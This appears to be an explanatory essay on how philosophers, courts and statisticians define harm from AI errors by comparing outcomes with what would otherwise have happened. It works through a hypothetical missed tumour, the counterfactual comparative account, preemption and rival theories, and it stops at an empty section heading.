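# Harm from AI errors when outcomes depend on what would otherwise have happened

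## Errors, outcomes and what would have happened anyway

On the most widely used accounts, an AI system's error harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Philosophers who study harm, courts that hear negligence claims and appeals, and the statisticians and computer scientists who evaluate automated decisions all make this kind of comparison, but they disagree about what to compare the outcome with and how certain the answer must be. The disagreement matters in practice because a minor error can determine whether someone lives, while a serious one can change nothing if the same result would have happened anyway.

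### The missed tumour

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read chest scans. The system reports one patient's scan as clear, although a tumour is visible on it, and the radiologist relies on the report. Four versions of the case share these facts and differ in the rest:

- (A) The radiologist, working alone, would have found the tumour while doctors could still cure it.
- (B) The radiologist, working alone, would have missed it too.
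- (C) The radiologist, working alone, would have found it, but no treatment would have helped.
- (D) A second reader catches the mistake the same day, and the patient starts treatment on time.

The system gives the same false "clear" on one scan in all four versions, but the consequences for the patient differ. In version A, she loses a cure. In version B, she gets the same late diagnosis she would have got in a hospital with no AI. In version C, she dies when she would have died anyway, but she loses months in which she would have known about her illness and could have planned for it. In version D, she loses a few hours.

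*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) assigns illustrative values to two cases in which a clinician working with an AI system misses a cancer. The value is −30 if she would have found the cancer unaided and 0 if she would have missed it either way. The large penalty reflects concern about what happens after a bad outcome if reviewers conclude that the clinician would not have made the mistake without the AI.

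An error is an output or action of an AI system that is wrong by a stated standard, whatever its consequences. The standard has to be stated because a report that misses a tumour too faint for any reader to see is false but does not fall short of competent practice. The outcome is what happens to the person afterwards, such as how long she lives, what she pays or whether she keeps her job. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "had the radiologist read the scan alone, she would have found the tumour". The comparison case, or baseline, is the alternative course of events against which one measures the actual outcome.

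In law, the but-for test counts an act as a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in the tort and criminal law of English-speaking countries. A further requirement, proximate cause, limits which causes carry liability. Courts similarly ask whether a mistake in legal proceedings caused "prejudice", meaning an effect on the result large enough to justify a remedy.

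In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), an employment discrimination case, the US Supreme Court described the but-for test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The court added that an event often has several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, the collision may depend on both. Likewise, the patient in Version A would have been cured if the AI system had flagged the tumour, or if the radiologist had looked at the scan herself. The AI's error and the radiologist's reliance on it are therefore both but-for causes.

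The result in version B depends on what we imagine happening instead. If the AI system had not been used, the radiologist would have missed the tumour, so the patient is no worse off than in that case. If the system had been used and had read the scan correctly, the diagnosis would have come in time for the patient to get whatever benefit treatment could offer. Both comparisons are reasonable. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system wants to know about the first, while a patient who was promised an accurate AI reading may care more about the second.

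### Why nobody observes the counterfactual

The four versions specify what would have happened without the error, but a real hospital has only the record of what did happen. In versions A, B and C, that record could be the same: a scan, a false report, a late diagnosis and a death. In version D, the record would differ because it would include the second reader's correction.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this obstacle the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Holland's model gives every unit of study u, here a patient, two potential responses. Y(u, t) is the response that one would observe if the unit received treatment t, and Y(u, c) is the response that one would observe if the same unit received the alternative c. The effect of t on u, relative to c, is the difference between them:

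Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

Let t be a reading with the AI system, c a reading by the radiologist alone, and Y the number of years the patient lives after the scan. In version A, Y might be 2 with t and 20 with c, an effect of −18 years. In versions B and C, Y might be 2 with either reading, an effect of zero. In each case the hospital sees only the 2 years with t, never the value with c. The effect also has no size until someone chooses c because, as Holland put it, "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause".

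The difficulty arises even without AI and with good records. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live another four years on the standard treatment but only one year with a new surgery. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors will see that she lived four years, but they will not learn that she would have died three years sooner with the surgery.

Holland described two ways round the problem, both of which rely on untestable assumptions. One is to assume that the relevant conditions stay the same. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago. For the missed tumour, the hospital could show the radiologist the scan again and assume that she reads it now as she would have read it then. That assumption is much less safe than the one about the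 room, particularly if she has since learned what happened to the patient.

The other way is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on each patient. The hospital could assign scans at random to AI-assisted or unaided reading and compare how long the two groups of patients live. The difference between the group averages estimates the AI system's average effect without anyone needing to know any patient's counterfactual. But an average can hide harm to individual patients. The hospital would find an average effect of zero if the system changed no diagnosis, and also if it caused ten patients to miss a cure and gave ten others an equal benefit.

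People still judge individual cases. The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg, interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), argues that people assign causes and responsibility by imagining how events might have gone differently. Gerstenberg's example is a small child who puts things into a shopping basket. The child's actions alone show that the child meant to help, but whether the child did help depends on how the trip would have gone otherwise. Gerstenberg also observes that people make more extreme claims about counterfactuals than about facts, because they know that no one can prove them wrong. A vendor and an injured patient will each give their own account of what the radiologist would have seen without the AI.

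### Harming and wronging

Whether an error left the patient worse off is a separate question from whether anybody treated her unjustly. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg drew this distinction in his 1980s work on the limits of criminal law. He defined harming a person as setting back one of their interests, where an interest is anything whose condition leaves them better or worse off. Wronging a person means treating them unjustly, through a morally indefensible act or omission. Somebody who attacks a stranger without provocation and is seriously injured when the stranger fights back has been harmed but not wronged by the stranger.

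Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) applied this distinction to AI systems in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*. They read Feinberg's notion of harm as a comparison with how the person would have fared had the activity not occurred, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. In their example of a wrong without a harm, a job seeker applies to two companies. One company's hiring algorithm rejects the application because the applicant belongs to a protected class. The other company makes an offer, which the applicant gladly accepts. The discrimination was unjust even though it changed nothing for the applicant, who disliked the first company and would have turned it down anyway.

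As examples of harm without a wrong, they suggest a layoff in which an automated system justifiably selects the employee, and a cancer-screening tool that returns a false negative. They add that the false negative becomes a wrong if it goes against clinical evidence or best practice. Calling the second example a harm assumes that the false negative left the patient worse off. That is true in version A, but in version B the patient was no worse off than with an unaided reading. Information about the system's output, however complete, could not distinguish the two versions.

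A patient may also have been wronged even if she was not harmed. If the hospital knew that its system often missed tumours of this type and told nobody, it treated the patient in version B no better than the patient in version A, though she lost nothing by it. Diberardino and colleagues think that by calling every bad effect a harm, writers on AI risk understating what companies and regulators owe people, because being wronged usually gives a person a claim against someone, and being harmed does not automatically do so.

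How far to take this is debatable. Diberardino and colleagues discuss a commercial algorithm that assigned extra care to hospital patients. It disadvantaged Black patients because it used the cost of past care as a measure of illness. They argue that the system also wronged the white patients who received more care as a result, because it treated them unjustly too. That is hard to accept without an explanation of what those patients could complain about, and Feinberg expected harmless wrongs to be rare.

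### Whether writers on AI now define harm

Diberardino and colleagues also reported that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define harm. They give no count, so this is a judgement from reading the field. Khan and Prithula (2026) later made much the same complaint in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, writing that the concept is "rarely defined with the precision required for serious analysis".

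Much recent work has tried to decide which kinds of harm to count. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue that AI safety should cover psychological as well as physical harm. They would leave out systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic norms, because existing safety engineering methods could not assess them. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has already expanded to include both milder problems and entirely new kinds of problem.

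Papers now define harm, and their definitions tend to be broad. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of real incidents, defines it as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests". *AI Harmonics* (2025), a risk assessment framework, refers to consequential damage that people, organisations, society or the environment experience as a result of the use or misuse of AI. Khan and Prithula list more than 66 types of harm and define harm in general as any adverse effect or damage from an action, event or condition. None of these definitions specifies what the outcome should be compared with. Words like "effect" and "result" imply a comparison, but a reader who wanted to classify version B would have to decide what to compare it with.

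Definitions of harm written as formulas have to be more explicit about what is being compared. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a decision as harmful to a person if and only if she would have been better off had nobody taken it, and its formula measures the loss against a specified default decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares pairs of actions, and counts an action as harming an individual if their outcome is worse under it than under the other action, even if it does better on average.

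This more exact work is itself disputed. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three tuberculosis treatments for which the counterfactual definition gives a circular ranking, in which the second is less harmful than the first and the third is less harmful than the second, yet the third is more harmful than the first. They prefer a definition based on expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes, which always gives a consistent ranking. *The Application Matters* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, raises a different objection. Statisticians often use the medical maxim "first, do no harm" to motivate counterfactual measures, but the post argues that the maxim concerns the relationship between one patient and one physician, which such measures cannot address. The gap that Diberardino and colleagues described has therefore narrowed mostly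 in technical papers, whose authors disagree about what should fill it.

### Testing, liability and incident scoring

Three kinds of practical work need a definition: testing AI systems, assigning liability and scoring incidents.

Testers usually have a system's outputs and the right answers, so they can calculate an error rate. All four versions of the missed tumour count equally in that rate. To learn how many patients the system left worse off, testers would also need to know what the clinicians would have decided without it and what treatment could then have achieved.

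In a negligence claim, a patient has to prove that the error caused harm in her own case. The patient in version A has to persuade the court that she would have been cured but for the error. The patient in version B has the same scan and false report, but she loses on causation if the court compares her outcome with what would have followed an unaided reading.

People who keep databases of AI incidents have to decide how to treat version D, a near miss in which an error could have led to injury or loss but did not. CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023), a framework from a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes potential from actual harm and covers both, provided the harm is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. A database that follows it can record version D as potential harm. Other schemes would leave it out. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*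 (2026), definitions of an AI incident still differ on whether they include harm that never occurred.

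## Harm as being worse off than one would have been

Comparing what happened to the patient with what would have happened without the AI system is also central to the leading philosophical definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account. *Doing Harm*, a reply to one of the account's defenders, formulates it as a single test for any event e and person S: e harms S if S would have been better off without e, and otherwise it does not. Carlson argues against the account in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, but thinks it is probably the most widely held view on the subject.

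### The definition

Most philosophers interpret "would have been better off" using possible worlds, an approach that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. S would have been better off without e if S is better off in the closest world without e, meaning the one most similar to the actual world. *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value* (Pitcovski and Peet, 2022) describes the usual standard of similarity, under which the closest worlds match the actual one until shortly before the event and obey the same laws of nature afterwards. The closest world in which the hospital did not use its AI system therefore contains the same patient, tumour and radiologist, and no extra staff.

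The account also gives harm a size. Let V be the value of a world for S, which Pitcovski and Peet define as the total of everything in it that is good or bad for S in itself, and not merely because of what it leads to. If w is the actual world and w* the closest world without e, the harm that e does to S is

V(w*) − V(w)

A positive result means that e harmed S by that amount. A negative one means that e benefited S, and zero means that it did neither.

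This formula measures overall harm, as opposed to harm in one respect, which philosophers call *pro tanto* harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives the example of life-saving surgery that harms a patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits her overall. Drawing on earlier work by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Hanna starts from the idea that an event can harm someone in one respect by being bad for her in itself, by bringing about something else that is bad for her in itself, or by preventing something good. The event harms her overall if these harms outweigh the corresponding benefits. Harms still matter when they do not outweigh the benefits, because the invasiveness of the surgery, for example, gives doctors a reason to look for a gentler treatment that works as well.

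### The four versions of the missed tumour

The event here is the hospital's use of the AI system to read the scan, so in the closest world without it the radiologist reads the scan alone. If each year of life adds one unit of value, using the system does the patient 18 units of harm in version A, where she lives 2 years instead of 20. In version B it does her none. In version D the second reader's correction limits the loss to a few hours, so the harm is tiny, but not zero if the delay made her any worse off. Hanna mentions an amendment that would exclude such small losses by counting an event as harming a person only if it leaves her worse off by at least a certain amount.

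Version C is harder to assess. The patient dies on the same day with or without the system, but because of the false report she spends months not knowing that she is ill. What she lost depends on the theory of well-being. If well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, the report may have benefited her by sparing her months of dread. If it consists of getting what one wants, and she would have wanted to settle her affairs and say goodbye, the report harmed her. The report also harmed her if knowing one's own situation is good in itself and that good outweighs the dread. These theories change only the value of V in the formula.

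The two comparisons available in version B correspond, on this account, to two events. Asking about the use of the system leads to the unaided reading, and asking about the false report probably leads to a correct one. Nothing in the definition favours either event. (Alastair Norcross lets the context of the conversation pick the alternative, an approach that *Some Acts Really Harm* rejects.)

The definition also allows one bad outcome to have several harmful events behind it. In version A, the purchase of the system, its false report and the radiologist's reliance on it all harmed the patient. Hanna reports Matthew Hanser's objection that the account counts too many harms. But an outcome can likewise have several but-for causes, and the Supreme Court in *Bostock* accepted that a collision could have more than one.

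### Why the account leads

This account is appealing partly because it is simple. A theory of well-being and knowledge of what would otherwise have happened are enough to work out whether an event was harmful, and by how much. The account also covers events that are nobody's act. In Bradley's example, a boulder that falls on someone harms them just as it would if somebody had pushed it. A false AI report can therefore count as harmful before anyone has decided whether the system is an agent or whether its designers were careless.

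The account works best for losses that cause no suffering. Pitcovski and Peet imagine an event that prevents someone from applying in time for a dream job she was expected to get. Her life goes on much as before, but she has lost something important. Death is the extreme case, because a person who dies painlessly never misses the years she would have had. Neil Feit, who defends the account, thinks its biggest advantage is how it handles the harm of death. Many errors in automated decisions cause the same kind of loss. If a bank wrongly rejects a person's loan application, she is as well off the day after as she was the day before, but she has lost the house she would have bought.

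In *Harm*, De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues that the account's neutrality between theories of well-being, one of its claimed advantages, is illusory. According to this criticism, people inevitably draw on ideas about well-being when they judge whether harm occurred, and the account has no place for those ideas. Version C supports this to some extent. Its formula works with any V but produces no result until someone chooses one, and two people who agree on every fact about the patient's last months can still disagree about whether the report harmed her. This limits what the definition can settle but hardly refutes it. A rival definition that built in one theory of well-being would be wrong if that theory were wrong.

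### Golf clubs and the omission problem

Bradley objects to the counterfactual comparative account with an example. Batman buys golf clubs, intending to give them to Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed Robin. Bradley finds this implausible: "Merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person." Philosophers call this the omission problem. If the same verdict applied generally, everyone would be harming countless people all the time by not giving them presents.

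Hanna denies that the problem is general. The account applies to events, and not giving a present is not obviously an event. Even a decision not to give may be harmless. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. In the closest world without that decision, Batman may have forgotten to decide or never had the idea, so Robin still has no Batmobile. The golf clubs case is different because Batman had already formed the intention to give them and would have done so if he had not changed his mind.

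Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin in that case. Hanna argues that the Joker harmed Robin by preventing him from getting the clubs, much as a thief harms a sick person by stealing medicine that a friend is bringing. But the Joker did this only by changing Batman's mind. If the Joker's act was harmful because of its effect on Robin, then Batman's change of mind must be harmful too, because it had the same effect. Hanna thinks the harm is slight. Hanna also thinks people resist the conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong or badly motivated, and Batman was entitled to keep his own clubs.

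Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, tries instead to save the ordinary verdict that Archie, who buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it, merely fails to benefit him. Klocksiem suggests treating Archie as unlikely to have given up the hat anyway, so the world in which Jughead gets it is not especially close. Intervening to stop a better outcome that was already going to happen is harm, while not intervening to bring about one that was never going to happen is merely a failure to benefit.

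Hanna replies that this works only for some versions of the story. If Archie kept the hat out of selfishness, he would probably have kept it anyway. But he may instead have kept it because a fashion critic mocked it and he feared Jughead would dislike it. In that case, the closest world in which he does not change his mind may be one in which he ignores the critic and gives Jughead the hat.

Klocksiem later took a different approach in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), separating principles about whether a harm exists from principles about who is responsible for it. This lets one accept that Robin suffered a harm without blaming Batman for it. *Doing Harm* criticises this proposal. Feit argues in *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017) that the disputed cases are cases of harming, of a kind he calls preventive harm, and that one can explain away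 the ordinary intuition that nobody did any harm.

Hanna's and Feit's replies reduce the moral weight of harm. Most people believe that harming someone is worse than failing to help them. If Batman harms Robin by keeping his own property, either he had a strong reason to give it away or some harms matter very little. Hanna takes the latter view, arguing that the definition identifies harms and that separate theories of rights and desert have to establish how much each one matters. Feit argues that the result fits several plausible views about the moral significance of harm. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails, and Carlson thinks the account is incompatible with the relevance of harm to morality and to a person's own interests. At the least, someone who adopts the definition cannot also treat "do no harm" as a strict rule. A company that withdrew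 a free and useful AI service would break that rule, because it would harm every user who had no equally good substitute.

### AI systems that fail to help

The vendor of the system that missed the tumour could say that it harmed nobody, because the tumour killed the patient and the system merely failed to help. Whether this defence works depends on what help the patient would otherwise have received. In version A, the radiologist would have found the tumour if the system had not been used, so the system deprived the patient of help, as the thief did to the sick person waiting for medicine. In version B, the radiologist would not have found the tumour. The vendor's description is then accurate if the comparison is with an unaided reading, but not if a working system was about to flag the tumour and an avoidable fault prevented it.

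Similar distinctions apply when a hospital has no AI system in use. Suppose a radiologist misses a tumour that an AI system would have found in time to save the patient. If nobody at the hospital ever thought of buying a system, there is no event that could count as harmful on this account. If a committee voted against buying one, the vote is an event, but in the closest world without it the committee might have run out of time, and the patient would still have died. If the hospital switched off a working system the week before her scan, the system would otherwise have read the scan and she would have lived. On Hanna's reasoning, switching it off harmed her as Batman's change of mind harmed Robin, though far more seriously.

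Whether an AI system's incomplete advice leaves a user worse off can depend on what she would otherwise have done. Suppose that a chatbot correctly answers a question about the dose of a painkiller but does not mention that the drug is dangerous in combination with another drug the user takes. The answer left her worse off if she would otherwise have asked a pharmacist who always checks for this, but not if she would otherwise have taken the painkiller without asking anyone. The answer is equally incomplete in both cases, and a transcript of the conversation would not show which case applied.

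### When nothing settles what would have happened

Golf clubs is an unusual case, and a defender of the account can accept an odd verdict about it. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (*Synthese*, 2026), the philosopher Adam Wingårdh considers objections from special cases to be of limited force and argues instead that counterfactual accounts get most standard cases wrong. In most of them, he argues, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would not have been. Counterfactual accounts allow an event to harm someone only if that person would have been better off without it, so if Wingårdh is right, they fail to count most ordinary victims as harmed.

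Wingårdh's objection implies that in most cases there is no fact about how the patient would have fared without the AI system. This is a more fundamental problem than Holland's, which is that nobody can observe what would have happened.

How that could be so depends on the theory of counterfactuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, Lewis and Stalnaker disagreed about whether two worlds can be equally close to the actual one. Stalnaker ruled out ties, so either the patient would have been better off or she would not have been. Lewis allowed ties, so on his view neither statement is true if the patient is better off in some of the closest worlds and not in others.

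Pitcovski and Peet showed in 2022 how easily ties arise. In one example, Ruth is driving through woods and plans to toss a coin at the next junction. If she turns right, she will very likely find treasure, and if she turns left, a gang will very likely kidnap and enslave her. She dies suddenly before she gets there. The worlds in which she lives and the coin lands heads are as close to the actual world as those in which she lives and it lands tails. If the rest of her life would have been worth 5 in one case and −5 in the other, the value of what her death took from her is indeterminate between 5 and −5.

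Pitcovski and Peet can accept that result, but they worry more about physics. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the laws of nature fix only probabilities, so a ball has a tiny chance of hanging in the air when someone lets go of it. There is also a tiny chance that a person who died at 20 would otherwise have lived on in constant agony because of a freak event in the brain. They suppose that the rest of this person's life is worth 2, 4 and 6 in three of the closest worlds and −10 in a fourth. The early death then ranges from a harm of 6 to a benefit of 10. Since almost any event has such freak alternatives, hardly any event would determinately harm anyone.

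More ordinary uncertainty could have the same effect in the missed tumour case. Version A stipulates that the radiologist would have found the tumour. In practice, she might have studied the other lung first, or a phone call might have interrupted her, and the state of the world when the scan arrived may not have determined what would happen.

Pitcovski and Peet examine several solutions. One is that a single world is always closest, as a brute fact. They reject this because the closest world could, for all anyone knows, be a freak one, so nobody could know that a genocide had harmed its victims. The more promising solutions are to judge harm by what happens in most of the closest worlds, or to treat freak worlds as more distant than normal ones. Either would restore the ordinary judgment about most harms.

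A drawback of this view is a strange asymmetry that arises when what actually happens is very improbable. Suppose that someone's life is heading for a total value of −100 and that a process begins that would raise it to 150. An event halts the process but, by an extraordinary chance, leads to a total of 200. The event benefits her by 50. If it had not happened, her life would have been worth 150, and the closest worlds with the event would have been the normal ones, where the total is −100. The absence of the event would therefore have benefited her by 250, although she is better off with the event. Pitcovski and Peet deny that such results require bizarre physics. In December 2020, for example, South Africa's national lottery drew the numbers 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and 20 people held winning tickets.

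They conclude that philosophers should probably reject the account, though they admit that no other account can explain the harm of death. But judging a past error by what happens in most of the closest worlds seems less problematic than they suggest. An investigator who asks whether a false report harmed a patient needs to know how she would have fared without it, but not how much good the report's absence would have done in a world without it, which is where the asymmetry appears. Although this repair replaces a plain yes or no with a proportion, the proportion is useful, since a patient who would have been cured in 99 of 100 equally close worlds has a stronger complaint than one who would have been cured in 55.

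### Rival accounts

Some philosophers avoid these difficulties by dropping the comparison with what would have happened. The simplest alternative is to compare the person with how she was before. This temporal account needs no closest worlds, but it fits the missed tumour badly. The day after the false report, the patient feels as she did the day before it, or perhaps better because of the good news, so on this account she has not been harmed in any version. A year later she is very ill and much worse off than before, but equally so in versions A, B and C. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the tumour but not the difference the report made.

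Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, nevertheless argues that the temporal account survives its supposed counterexamples and is more plausible than the counterfactual one, though it must be paired with a non-comparative account. *What it means for an event to harm* holds that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. The question is then whether the report caused the patient's decline. It plausibly did in version A. Version B raises the problem of preemption, in which one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced, so the answer depends on the theory of causation.

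On non-comparative accounts, as Gardner (2014) describes them, harm is a state of affairs that is bad for a person, and its badness does not derive from a comparison with some other state. Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman have defended views of this type, on which harming someone means causing her to be in a bad state, such as pain. These views are most attractive where comparison fails, as with a child born with a painful condition who could not have been born without it.

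The patient in the missed tumour case ends up in a bad state, and in version A the false report helped to put her there. But the pain of her last weeks is a smaller loss than the 18 years of life she missed, and being dead is not a painful state. Counting early death as a bad state would still require a comparison, because a death is early only relative to a later one. In *Explaining Harm*, Pitcovski (2022) accordingly accepts that the counterfactual account handles deprivation better than causal accounts can. Pitcovski still rejects it, arguing that not every bad state that depends on an event adds to the harm the event does.

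Hanser proposes that harm is an event in which a person loses a basic good, such as one of her powers. Someone who goes blind is harmed because she loses her sight, whatever her overall level of well-being. Death takes away all of a person's powers at once, so it can count as a grave harm on this account. But the account has trouble explaining how much harm a death does. A patient who dies 18 years early loses far more than one who dies a day early, yet both lose every power they had. Pitcovski and Peet make the underlying point by citing Duncan Purves's remark that death also deprives people of goods they would have had in the future. Version C raises a different difficulty, because the patient never knew she was ill and so cannot have lost that knowledge. The months in which she could have planned for her death count as a loss only if one asks what she would have done with them.

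In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg reject both the counterfactual and the causal accounts and define harm as a negative influence on well-being.

### Bradley's proposal to drop the concept

After surveying this disagreement, Bradley concluded that the problem was the concept of harm itself. His 2012 paper *Doing Away With Harm* calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommends replacing it with better-behaved notions. He argues in part that an adequate account must fit people's judgements about cases, work with any theory of well-being, keep moral verdicts out of the definition and explain why harm matters. The golf clubs case shows that these demands can conflict, because the definition that best explains the harm of death also counts keeping one's own property as harming someone. *Harm as negative prudential value* rejects Bradley's recommendation as premature, arguing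 that philosophers have not explored the non-comparative approach far enough.

Investigators of the missed tumour could follow Bradley's advice fairly easily. In version A, they could write that the system's report was false, that the patient lived 2 years after it, and that she would have lived 20 years with an unaided reading. They would avoid the argument about whether failing to help is a way of harming, but they would still have to justify the figure of 20 and explain why they compared her outcome with what would have followed an unaided reading rather than a correct report from the same system.

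## When another cause would have produced the same outcome

Bradley had another reason, besides the golf clubs example, for wanting to give up the concept of harm. Suppose Batman drops dead of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. Most people would say that the heart attack harmed Batman. The counterfactual comparative account implies that it did not, because without it the cannonball would have killed him.

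Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an outcome and thereby stops a second cause that would have produced it. In overdetermination, two or more causes operate together, and each is enough to produce the outcome. Mistakes by AI systems can fit either pattern. In version B of the missed tumour, the system's false report replaces a mistake the radiologist would have made herself. If a hospital has two systems read every scan, both may miss the same tumour.

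### Why the account finds no harm

The closest world without the heart attack is the same as the actual one until shortly before Batman's death, so the cannonball is already on its way and he lives a millisecond longer. The harm the heart attack did him, V(w*) − V(w), is the value of that millisecond, which is practically nothing. The formula leaves out the decades he might have enjoyed with neither the heart attack nor the cannonball.

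A case of Alastair Norcross's, now known as "Dark Knight", has an even stranger result. Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher, Phil, and chokes him. Knight is in anger management, and he chokes Phil because he is applying the techniques he learned there. Otherwise he would have dismembered him. Suppose that the encounter is worth 0 to Phil if Knight leaves him alone, −10 if Knight chokes him and −100 if Knight dismembers him. The closest world without the choking is the one with the dismemberment, so the harm is

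−100 − (−10) = −90

The choking therefore benefited Phil by 90 units. The world in which Knight leaves him alone is not part of the comparison, because Knight would not have left him alone.

*Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) illustrates overdetermination with a case in which two people independently shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. If the first gunman had not fired, the second gunman's shot would still have killed the victim, so the first gunman's shot did no harm. The same reasoning applies to the second gunman, so neither shot harmed the victim, even though he died.

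Some cases with a similar structure favour the account. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman imagines someone who pulls a pedestrian out of the path of a drunk driver and dislocates her shoulder. She would otherwise have died, and it seems right that the rescuer did her no overall harm. In *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, Northcott (2021) argues that intuition goes against a simple counterfactual theory of causation in only some cases of preemption. A repaired account of harm therefore has to imply that the choking was harmful without implying that the rescue was.

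### Harming someone together

Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that several events can harm a person together even if none of them does so alone. Feit later developed this idea of plural harm, which leaves the counterfactual comparative account as it is for single events and extends it to groups. Carlson and colleagues state a simple version, on which a group of events harms a person if and only if

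- the person would have been better off if none of the events had occurred, and
- no smaller group within it meets that condition.

The two shots meet both conditions. The victim would have lived if neither shot had been fired, but taking away only one would not have saved him. The second condition excludes irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing nearby. Defenders of plural harm compare such a group to pearls that together form a circle, although no single pearl is a circle.

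Suppose three people shoot at once and any two of the shots are enough to kill. On the simple version, each pair of shots harms the victim, but the three shots together do not, because they contain a smaller group that does. Feit thinks this version is incomplete and therefore also counts any combination of harmful groups as harmful.

Carlson and colleagues reply with the example of a man who takes two painkillers for a terrible headache when one would have been enough. The pills cure the headache, but the combination gives him heartburn. If he had not taken one, he would still have taken the other. Each pill harms him, since he would have been better off with only the other one, and on Feit's version it follows that the two together harm him. But with neither pill he would still have the headache, so the two together also benefit him by the matching definition of benefit, which Feit accepts.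 Carlson and colleagues consider it obvious that the same events cannot both harm and benefit someone overall.

Returning to the simple version would avoid this contradiction, but that version fails on what looks like a textbook case of harming together. Two people each inject a victim with a substance that is harmless by itself, and the mixture kills him. Each injection meets the first condition by itself, because without it he would have lived. The pair therefore contains a smaller harmful group and does not count as harmful.

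Both versions have trouble with late shots. Suppose one gunman kills the victim and another then fires at the corpse, and the second shot would have killed the victim if the first had not. Both versions count the two shots as a harmful group, even though the second hit a dead man. By the same reasoning, the cannonball helped to harm Batman. Dark Knight raises the opposite problem, because the dismemberment never happened and cannot be grouped with the choking. Feit instead groups the choking with the feelings of rage that would have led to the dismemberment. But if Knight would have left Phil alone without the rage, the rage meets both conditions by itself, and the choking is no longer part of the harmful group.

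Plural harm is a sensible way to measure how much the victim lost to the two simultaneous shots. But it is a poor guide to which events caused the loss, because an event can belong to a harmful group without having affected the person.

### Comparing with doing nothing

Immerman's "worse than nothing" account keeps the comparison but changes the baseline. You harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. If Knight had done nothing, the encounter would have been worth 0 to Phil instead of −10, so the choking harmed him. If the rescuer had done nothing, the pedestrian would have died, so the rescue did not harm her. The account also fits the ordinary view that Batman does not harm Robin in the golf clubs case, because Batman leaves Robin no worse off than if he had done nothing.

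This works for Dark Knight because the same man is behind the choking and the threatened dismemberment. It does not help when the two causes have different sources. For example, without the heart attack, the cannonball would still have killed Batman. In one of Immerman's examples, two rival gangs each order a member to kill a politician, and one member does so knowing that the other would have done it otherwise. Immerman accepts that the killer did not harm the politician, who would have died anyway if the killer had done nothing. For cases with several agents, Immerman suggests also asking what would have happened if none of them had done anything. This can show that their actions were harmful together, but Immerman leaves open how to divide the harm between them.

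Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object to this account because people often do several things at once. Suppose Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song, and would have kicked him even without singing. If the kick is worth −10 to Brian and the song 4, Brian ends up at −6. He would have been at 0 if Alexander had done nothing, so the account implies that the singing harmed him. If the kick is worth −4 and the song 10, Brian ends up at 6, and the account implies that the kick did no harm. The ordinary counterfactual account gets both cases right because it removes only the action being assessed.

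Johansson and Risberg consider several revisions. One is to ask only whether Alexander's total effect on Brian was harmful, but that would not identify which of his actions did the harm. Another is to compare the singing with a world in which Alexander neither sings nor does anything else instead. This fails if he only wanted to show that he could do two things at once, because he would then have left out the kick too. A third is to ask what would have happened if the singing had been the only thing he did. That gives the right verdict on Alexander but fails when actions work only in combination. In their example, a woman injects someone with two chemicals that together cause enormous pleasure, though either alone would have caused enormous pain. Each injection would count as harmful, although the two together did only good.

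The objection matters for AI systems because their reports often cover several findings. Suppose a scan shows a blood clot and a tumour. The system reports the clot, which the radiologist would have missed and would have killed the patient within days. It also reports that there is no tumour, although the radiologist would have found it. If the system had done nothing, the patient would have died of the clot, so on Immerman's account the false statement about the tumour did not harm her. To find out how much that statement harmed her, an investigator has to keep the correct finding and change only the false one.

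### Choosing which alternatives count

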